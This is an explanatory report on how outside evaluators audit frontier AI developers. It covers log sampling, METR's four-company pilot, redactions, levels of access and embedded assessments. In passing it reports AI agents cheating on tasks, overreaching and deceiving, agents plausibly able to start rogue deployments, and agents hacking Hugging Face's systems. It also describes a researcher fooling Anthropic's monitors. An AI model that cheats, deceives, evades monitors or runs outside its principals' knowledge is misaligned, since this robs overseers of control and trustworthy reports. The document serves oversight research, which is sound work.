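If 5% of the logged jobs are missing from the disclosed results, a random sample of 60 logged jobs will include at least one missing job with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Finding rarer omissions takes a much larger sample. The same calculation applies to the random challenges that expose a swapped model.

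| Share of jobs missing | Chance of finding one in a sample of 60 | Chance of finding one in a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% |

Checking a sample of jobs works well for catching habitual omission, but it is likely to miss one damning run among thousands. The auditor should therefore check every job for the tests that matter most, such as hacking tests on the release candidate in the month before launch.

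A missing job does not prove that the developer hid it, because the job may have crashed or staff may have been debugging the test. The run labels that the international network of AI institutes recommends help to tell these cases apart. But a developer could label an unwelcome evaluation as training or debugging to remove it from the list that the auditor samples, so the auditor should sample some jobs from those categories too. Many tests also send prompts to a model already running for other staff, so the auditor may need the server's request log as well as the job list.

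All of this fails if the developer can edit the log. Suppose the developer ran 10,000 evaluation jobs and disclosed results for 9,500. If it deletes the other 500 jobs before handing over the log, the auditor could check every remaining job against the disclosed results and find nothing wrong. The 95% figure assumes that the undisclosed jobs are still in the log.

A log is harder to edit if an outsider holds a copy. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own billing records, although some developers own their data centres or have close commercial ties to the provider. The developer could give an outsider a hash of the log every day, before it knows which jobs an auditor will pick. An auditor could also add up the hours of all the logged jobs and compare the total with the hours that the chips were running. But an evaluation may use a tiny fraction of the computing power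 of a training run, so a deleted test's hours could fall within the margin of error.

Brundage and colleagues call the difficulty of confirming that a company has left out nothing material the "completeness problem". They suggest that auditors could request a comparison of declared and logged computing, but they consider this technically hard and expect auditors to take claims about computing power on trust in more basic audits. They propose four levels of assurance. At the second, which they estimate would cost about $1 million or more, auditors would spend months with a company and repeat a sample of its internal tests. They expect this to catch the cherry-picking of favourable results, but not long-running concealment. Only the fourth level, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections, would reliably detect deliberate selective disclosure, and they judged it infeasible in January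 2026.

Employees can also provide evidence, since someone who deletes a log entry usually has colleagues who know about the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for reporting omissions. They also want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. Financial auditing has a similar, well-established rule that auditors who cannot get the evidence they need must qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

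### Written assurances

Evaluators have also asked a frontier developer in writing whether it has left anything out. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI answered what METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". METR wrote that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR removed the specific wording from its report, so the public cannot judge the exact questions. Lucas Sato of METR said that this removal and the others did not affect the conclusions.

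METR gave more detail that November, when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its report lists each assumption behind the assessment next to a summary of OpenAI's assertions. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any methods or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. It also said that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results, which is the assertion most relevant to completeness. METR assumed that these statements were true and had not independently verified any of them.

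That assertion covers every private test that OpenAI had run, including ones METR would never have thought to request. But it could still be true if OpenAI had withheld an unfavourable result that contradicted METR's findings only indirectly or concerned something outside the core results, or a method that improved performance considerably but not drastically. A more useful assurance would be that the company has handed over every result for a named capability since a given date, apart from a numbered list of exclusions. An auditor could check that statement against a log.

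Later versions of the questions reached more companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the participating companies use in-house. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for the pilot. OpenAI then updated its answers to key claims in the pilot's questionnaire for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The pilot's results may be incomplete because any company could withdraw without METR telling the public. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company left after seeing where its assessment was heading. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

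A developer that gave METR a false assurance would currently risk mainly its reputation. METR cannot fine anyone, but it could withdraw its conclusion and explain why, and other evaluators would then have reason to doubt the company's later answers. This would happen only if someone discovered the falsehood, and a public break would hurt both sides because METR depends on the companies for access. The stakes are higher in financial auditing, where managers sign a letter confirming that they have given the auditor all the relevant records. US securities rules forbid officers of listed companies to mislead the auditor, and auditors still may not rely on the letter alone.

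Even so, a written answer is useful. A developer that stays silent about a bad result can later say that nobody asked, but if it denies in writing that the result exists, it has made a false statement that employees who know about the result can report. The answer is more useful if a named person who has seen the internal results signs it, and more useful still if the evaluator can check those results itself. METR may be able to do this at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

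## Intermediaries that collect results from several developers

An intermediary receives private material from several developers and releases only agreed findings. It can ask them all the same questions in the same month and compare their answers. METR could not make that comparison when it sent OpenAI its assurance checklist, because it had only one company's answers. The fullest public example of an intermediary is METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ran from February to May 2026.

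### How METR's pilot worked

The idea dates from autumn 2025, when METR's *Progress Report* (2025) listed an industry-wide assessment of loss-of-control risk among its aims. Until then, outside evaluators had mostly examined one model at a time, around its release. METR chose to assess whole companies, in an exercise it could repeat periodically, because the agents it worried about were already working inside them.

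METR negotiated agreements with the companies, with advice from a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026). The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI in-house, and how fast progress was going. METR also ran its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure.

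METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company read its report and decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. METR then wrote the joint report, which came out on 19 May. The companies saw a near-final draft a week before publication. METR describes this as a notice, not a request for approval, though it made small edits for accuracy or to add information. The companies had no right to approve the joint report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

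METR holds confidential information from four competing developers and sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they discuss it by codename. A joint report makes this separation harder to maintain, because someone has to look at information from all four companies to write it.

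METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission). It also concluded that the agents could not have made one that would withstand a serious effort to shut it down.

Some of the evidence for that conclusion could only have come from an intermediary. Companies can catch a misbehaving agent by monitoring its written reasoning, but only if the model has to write its reasoning down, which depends on design details that developers keep secret. METR used information about the architecture of all four companies' models to publish a single statement that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without its chain of thought. Competitors learn very little about any one design from this statement, which an outsider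 without private access could not have established.

### The redaction statement

In the joint report's redaction statement, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. This offers limited reassurance, because companies could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that companies removed several interesting details that the report does not mention.

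So the statement covers the report's conclusions but not how much of the evidence remains. The same statement could appear in a report that had one sentence removed and in another that had ten pages removed. Companies could help readers tell these cases apart, with little effort, by giving the number of removals or a line on the subject of each.

METR also discloses what it chose to hold back. It had a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Any careful auditor would drop a claim it could not defend, but relevance is a looser test, and METR applied it while it needed the same companies' goodwill for the next assessment.

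### What a joint report reveals about one company

METR also tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, which makes it hard for a reader to draw conclusions about a single company, such as Meta.

METR's main finding is that internal agents could have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. The limit on robustness covers every agent at all four companies, so it applies to each company, including Meta. The claim that agents could have started a small deployment may not apply to each company, because it is a general statement that might rest mainly on evidence from one or two of them.

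Pooled numbers are also hard to break down by company. Secure AI Now's policy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* highlights METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. If four companies' models contributed equal numbers of successful runs, that figure alone could mean a 16% cheating rate for each company, or 64% for one and zero for the other three. METR also collected 44 incidents of overreach or deception by agents from public reports, its own tests, and private disclosures by the companies. A company that monitors its agents well will find more incidents to report, so a long list may be a sign of good practice.

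Facts attributed to a named company can mislead too. The report includes a separate exercise in which a METR researcher, working inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost at once if it had been monitoring the researcher's notes. A casual reader might conclude that Anthropic has the weakest monitors of the four companies, when it is the one that let someone attack its monitors from within. If naming companies has this effect, a developer is safest giving no more access than the others do. This is a better reason for METR's reluctance to compare companies than its need for good relations with them.

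METR has seen a good deal of developers' private evidence but avoids ranking them. Other organisations do rank them, at present without having seen that evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives developers letter grades. In July, Anthropic came first overall and led in five of six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The Institute works largely from public documents and companies' survey answers, so a developer can improve its ranking by writing better documents.

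As a compromise, an intermediary could tell each company privately how it compares with the unnamed others and publish only the spread, for instance that the share of agent activity under monitoring ranged from 40% to 95%. With four participants, this would still reveal something about individual companies, as the federated queries did. But readers would at least learn whether a problem is shared across the industry or limited to one company.

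### Silent exit

A company could leave the pilot without a public announcement until it approved the first non-public fact for publication. The private report came before that decision, so a company could read what METR thought of it and then withdraw.

To see how this affects the evidence, suppose 100 companies join such an exercise and the evaluator has a seriously bad finding about 30 of them. Half of those 30 leave. Of the other 70, seven leave for harmless reasons, such as a lack of staff time.

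| What the reader sees | Companies | With a bad finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company appears in the report | 78 | 15 | 19% |
| The company announced that it left | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| The company is absent, and exits are secret | 122 | 45 | 37% |

The last row adds 100 companies that never joined, 30 of which would also have had a bad finding. Before anyone publishes anything, each company has a 30% chance of a bad finding. A public exit would raise that to 68%, so a company would be very reluctant to leave publicly. If exits are secret, the chance is only 37%, because outsiders can't tell companies that left from those that never joined. The companies that stay look better than the full group that joined, although no company has improved its conduct.

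Amazon and xAI do not appear in the real pilot's joint report, although METR lists Amazon as a past partner in pilot risk assessments and xAI has given METR access and computing resources. Nothing suggests that either company joined and then left, and METR may never have asked them, but a reader cannot rule out that one of them withdrew.

Without the exit option, the pilot might have had fewer participants, or none. Secure AI Now treats the option as a constraint of voluntary cooperation rather than a flaw in METR's design. Instead of abolishing it, METR could publish a count of withdrawals, as with refused queries. "Five began and four finished" would be enough to warn readers, and the company that left would keep most of its anonymity. METR could also let companies leave quietly only until they have seen their private reports, and make any later departure public.

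### Whether METR has repeated it

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but had published no second joint report by early December. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two exercises, the pilot and one from August to October that covered only Anthropic.

That work produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026. A second joint exercise could have examined whether OpenAI or Google has sped up by as much, since the pilot had collected trends in the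 pace of progress from all four companies.

The redaction statement also described far heavier redactions than the pilot's. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A deeper study of one company will uncover more that the company wants to hide than a study of four, whose findings can be stated vaguely enough for all of them to accept.

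Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September against accepting vagueness as a compromise. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Developers would then learn from one another's methods, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and readers could judge how good the evaluators are. She adds that people have tried sharing evidence privately between laboratories and found it very difficult.

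Her last benefit is the hardest for an intermediary to provide. If the intermediary releases only agreed findings, a lenient evaluator and a strict one may publish nearly the same text. Yet six weeks later her own organisation published the Anthropic study under a redaction right that METR had accepted as a condition of access. Outside readers will see some evidence only in summary or not at all, and for that evidence someone has to trust an intermediary.

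METR may gain a view across companies by another route. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic has named METR, SecureBio and Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Only METR is on both lists. But its work at OpenAI will concern alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so its findings at the two companies will cover different questions. Contracts may also limit how far METR can combine what it learns at each company.

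### Other bodies that could do the job

| Body | How it gets its material | Who pays | Developers reached | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (2026 pilot) | Agreements with the companies | Donors, plus free computing from developers | Four | A joint report with company-approved facts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | British government | At least three | Selected findings, often with models named |
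| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements | US government | Five | Whatever the parties choose to release |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members share with one another | Member companies | At least six | General guidance on good practice |
| MLCommons | Its own prompts, put to the models | Largely its members | Any whose model it can query | Safety grades for named models |
| AVERI | One double-blind pilot | Donors | One | How the test ran, without the score |
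| Commercial assurers | A contract with each client | The client | Varies by firm | What the contract allows |

All of these bodies depend on consent for anything a developer keeps private. They differ mainly in what they can afford to publish.

Britain's AI Security Institute takes no money from developers and has technical staff who test unreleased models. It has also published side-by-side figures that METR avoided in its pilot, such as cheating rates for an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. It did this while relying on the companies for access, so that reliance does not rule out comparison. However, it is part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

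The American institute CAISI has formal agreements with more developers than any other intermediary. According to Tech Policy Press, it has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Tech Policy Press doubts that the institute is free of industry influence and wants its research to go beyond national security. Very little of the testing becomes public. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies may volunteer their strongest models for government review up to 30 days before release. The review framework is confidential, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September, and neither side has to release results or disclose that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted Astra. Outsiders would not otherwise have known about that review, and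 they still do not know who left METR's pilot.

The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, Amazon and Meta joined the next year, and in 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum therefore has a standing legal channel between rivals, which METR had to build from nothing. But it answers to the companies it would be auditing. Its executive director speaks for it in Congress, and did so before a House subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum could sensibly pass warnings between members, but outsiders would have little reason to accept its verdict on any of them.

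MLCommons probably produces the most comparable results. Its AILuminate benchmark gives every model the same hidden prompts and grades the answers on a five-point scale. MLCommons' members include companies whose models it grades, but hiding the prompts partly protects the test from them. Like Gray Swan, it produces new results and does not see the developers' own records. AVERI, founded by Miles Brundage, who led the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal, addresses private records more directly, but its one published test covered a single small Google model.

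Commercial firms have staff, legal departments and long practice in guarding clients' secrets, but they also depend on repeat business from those clients. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact from September 2026, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, which may bring these firms a good deal of work. The pact sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and companies need not publish the results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes. Six companies could therefore each satisfy the pact with a private audit that nobody could compare with the others.

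### When two rivals test each other

Developers can also do without an intermediary. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its models' outer safeguards so they would not block the other's tests.

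Each company reported some results that were favorable to the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models respected the priority of system instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models. On a test of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more errors. Which company's models did better depends on how refusals are weighed against errors, and the two companies had no shared rule for this.

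A competitor makes a good examiner in some ways because it has capable staff, knows where models tend to fail, and has no reason to be gentle. But it also has a reason to be harsh, and its tests fit its own models best. Anthropic relied partly on Claude models to probe and grade OpenAI's models, although models used as graders may score models from their own family more favourably. Both companies warned against reading the results as an exact comparison.

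The exercise left out most of what an auditor would want. Neither company opened the records of its past tests or submitted an unreleased model. The tests covered behaviour such as deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests, rather than the dangerous capabilities that determine a risk rating. No third party held the transcripts, and Google, Meta and xAI did not take part.

The arrangement also depended on two competitors whose relations were not entirely friendly. Shortly before the findings came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. It cited terms that bar customers from using the model to build competing products, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Such an arrangement lasts only as long as both companies want it to, and cooperation on anything more sensitive raises competition law questions.

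### Who needs whom

A reader commented under METR's summary of the pilot that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR makes a similar point, saying that its work relies on strong working relationships with developers and that this influenced both the exit option and its handling of redactions. A developer that fell out with METR could still publish its own tests and hire another evaluator, while METR would lose its only source of evidence.

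METR lists 15 reports of model evaluations since 2023. It wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers, and all 12 concern models from only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), neither of which took part.

METR has made the most progress on the funding part of the problem. It relies on donations and refuses even those made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which supervises the same developers under EU law. Developers give METR free computing, but they also compete with it for staff. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has said that judging safety arguments takes researchers who might otherwise work at the laboratories, and that METR has to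 pay them accordingly. In September 2026, Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that METR was struggling to hire enough of these researchers despite its fundraising.

A common proposal is pooled funding, in which developers pay into one fund and an independent board pays the evaluators. Commercial evaluators would then no longer fear losing a client. Little would change for METR, because no client pays it now. A fund could buy the computing that METR gets free and raise evaluators' salaries, but it could not make a company share its files.

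A third party could also assign evaluators to developers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites experts who doubt evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, some plants instead received a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other technicians rechecked a sample of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment made these changes together, so assignment may not account for all of the improvement.

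Frontier AI is a harder case. Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could measure smoke, but only a handful of groups can judge whether a frontier model's hacking test was well run, and a random draw might assign a biology specialist to the job. A developer must also trust each new evaluator with its secrets, and a yearly rotation would spread those secrets more widely. A board could still choose from a short approved list and give the company one veto. The rechecks would be the easiest part to adopt. A second evaluator could regrade a random sample of the transcripts the first had examined, and the first would know in advance that this might happen.

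Published conflict-of-interest rules are the easiest remedy to adopt, and METR already has some, including a promise to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. These rules let readers discount a finding, but they do not change the bargaining position that produced it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still found external reviews in the industry "far from independent", though this was before METR's pilot gave evaluators more editorial freedom.

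Evaluators would have more leverage if developers had something to lose by refusing. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, security companies and the big audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, but that no system requires and rewards independent evaluation. Insurers could supply part of the reward. They have no trusted outside basis for pricing catastrophic AI risk, so an insurer might refuse cover, or charge far more for it, until a developer produced an assessment from an evaluator the insurer chose. A developer that abandoned an assessment would then have to explain why to its insurer, even if the public never heard about it.

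## Depth of access, from document review to evaluators inside the developer

If an insurer demands an outside assessment, the assessment's value depends on how much the evaluator saw. Developers have given evaluators access ranging from a public report to working inside the company's offices, and each increase in access leaves less to take on trust.

| What the evaluator receives | Example | What the evaluator still takes on trust |
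|---|---|---|
| A published summary | A system card | Everything behind the scores |
| Written answers to questions | OpenAI's questionnaire answers to METR | That the answers are true |
| Internal test runs | Transcripts from OpenAI's work on gpt-oss | That the developer supplied the runs that matter |
| An unredacted risk report | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | That the report cites the important evidence |
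| Employee-like access | METR's work inside Anthropic | That nothing important lies outside the agreed scope |

A developer's written answers are easier to trust when the auditor also has access to the model. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received OpenAI's answers, a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. With that access, METR could check answers about how the model reasons, but not answers about OpenAI's past tests.

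### Reading the developer's test runs

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach the "High" risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework. Its staff tried to do this themselves with biology and hacking tasks. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company therefore asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks.

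METR (2025) received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a retrained version of o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Its account lists no transcripts from gpt-oss-120b itself. OpenAI ran the experiments on that model after the review, so the assessors could still improve the tests.

ProtocolQA, an important test, measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a flaw in that test could affect a model's risk rating. METR asked for extra checks. OpenAI fixed problems in an earlier version that had overstated performance and reran all the models. Someone who saw only the final scores could not have asked for those checks in time.

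METR made 17 recommendations. According to its model card, OpenAI adopted nine, while METR counts eight as implemented and a ninth as partly addressed, which may explain the difference. In the ninth, METR asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI first described its decision as a holistic judgement and later said it had internal pre-registered thresholds for biological and chemical risk. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the registration procedure. METR could therefore check how OpenAI ran its tests but not which result would have changed the rating.

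OpenAI also limited the scope of the review. Recommendations had to concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights at all.

### Reviewing a developer's risk report

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic removes some passages from its reports before publishing them. METR published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026, using non-public material for each.

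For the first review, METR (2025) received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Anthropic also shared a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Such a critique is especially useful to an auditor because it can include doubts that staff raised before the company settled on its public wording. In March 2026, for a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions.

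METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was published in May. It concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. An outsider who found the public argument thin could not have known whether the missing support was confidential. METR had seen additional non-public material and still found the argument inadequate, though the risk itself may have been very low.

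METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report at different depths. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. The other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was part of METR's 11-week study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so the team also had extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reviewer with only the report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but usually needs the data it summarises to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

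### Two scales for depth

Two similarly named proposals from January 2026 grade the depth of outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, proposes Access Levels (AL1 to AL3), which describe what evaluators receive when they test a model for dangerous capabilities.

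Both scales use the same terms for access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word, and often the ability to train the model further. White-box access gives them access to everything, including the model's internal calculations.

| Level | Time | Access to the model | Evidence about the developer's own tests |
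|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | At least 20 business days | Black-box | Assertions about internal runs, including conflicting results |
| AL2 | At least 20 business days | Grey-box | A detailed description of the methods behind reported results |
| AL3 | More than 20 business days | White-box | Full internal reports and transcripts |
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box | Written statements and a little non-public information |
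| AAL-2 | Months at least | Grey-box | Samples of logs, computing records, and a rerun of some internal tests |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box | Detailed logs and authority to examine any decision |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | White-box | Tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice |

Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-1 costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules. The estimates for the higher levels are very uncertain. AAL-3 might be feasible in early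 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

Current practice falls far short of the time requirements. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while AL1 requires 20 business days. They add that extra information is less valuable under a short deadline because evaluators have no time to use it.

Both scales pair evidence about past tests with deeper access to the model, but an auditor of results may not need both. In the gpt-oss review, METR read transcripts, which belong to AL3, but its list of what OpenAI shared doesn't include access to a model. Charnock and colleagues say companies can mix levels. For checking results, the best mix would often be full transcripts and methods with little or no access to the model. Transcripts can reveal dangerous content and elicitation methods, but nobody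 can steal a model's weights from them.

### When more data can replace access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. In place of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to reach a verdict from whatever information it received. They varied the depth of the probe's access to the audited model, the number of responses it had, and its size, which was their measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw scores or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and answer, starting with the layer nearest the answer.

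| Audit task | Models audited | Responses available | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Detect that a developer reported the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Up to 1,400 per model | Access |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | The first hidden layer the probe could see |

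On the first task, extra responses reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for moderately large probes, while deeper access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. The gap being estimated is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

The share of test runs in which a model cheats is also an average over outputs, if a reader can recognise cheating from the transcript. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen transcripts has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. With 2,500 transcripts, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. An auditor who wants this figure should ask for more transcripts before asking for access to the model's internals.

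On the second task, more data did not make up for limited access. Goyal and colleagues measured the chance that the probe would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With access only to the model's yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of how many responses it had. The false answer was a real answer from the genuine model to a different question, so the answer alone did not reveal the swap. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the answer 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Even with all of these, the average was only about 0.7. Extra responses helped once the probe had access to the model's internals, but only up to about 100 per model.

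An auditor has the same difficulty if a developer replaces a dangerous reply in a transcript with a harmless one. Reading ten times as many transcripts will not expose the swap. The auditor needs to rerun the prompt, see the model's internal values, or have a record made during the run that the developer could not alter, such as an attested transcript from an enclave. The experiment used tiny models with five input features, and the simulated developer did not forge any internal values, so its numbers may not carry over to frontier models.

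Detecting lies fell between the other two tasks. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 on average, and with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer it scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer it scored 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer that refused to expose its model's internals could instead offer 30 times as many transcripts, with only a small loss in audit accuracy. This tradeoff varies by model. Audit quality based only on the text of the replies ranged from 0.78 for the Mistral model to 0.91 for Gemma.

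These scores apply to one kind of lie, in which the model's instructions told it to deceive. With the most data and full access, the probe averaged 0.99 on that kind but only 0.67 on kinds that were not in its training data. More data usually made it slightly worse on the new kinds, perhaps because it learned details specific to the old one. An auditor who builds a detector from examples the developer supplies could have the same problem.

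### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they worked on seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. OpenAI's own report covered the events before and after.

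*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment at OpenAI that was planned to take two days. The evaluators had to ask how OpenAI had assembled the datasets, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had limitations. OpenAI agreed to two further visits. The three evaluators reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts containing 1.2 million messages. Reading every transcript themselves would have meant about 72 a day each. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and spent about $400,000 on access to the models that ran them.

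If the evaluators had accepted the first set of transcripts, their report would have relied on weaker evidence, and readers might not have known. Future agreements could require the developer to provide a full index of the relevant runs before the visit, so that evaluators can choose what to read. The ban on querying the main model also limited what the evaluators could establish. Transcripts show what a model did, but testing an explanation for its behaviour usually requires changing something and running the model again. An investigation of a single week also cannot show whether similar problems had appeared in earlier test runs.

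### Evaluators with employee-like access

Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They count the OpenAI investigation as the second embedded assessment in frontier AI. The first was METR's three-week pilot in March 2026, the attack on Anthropic's monitors described in METR's joint report.

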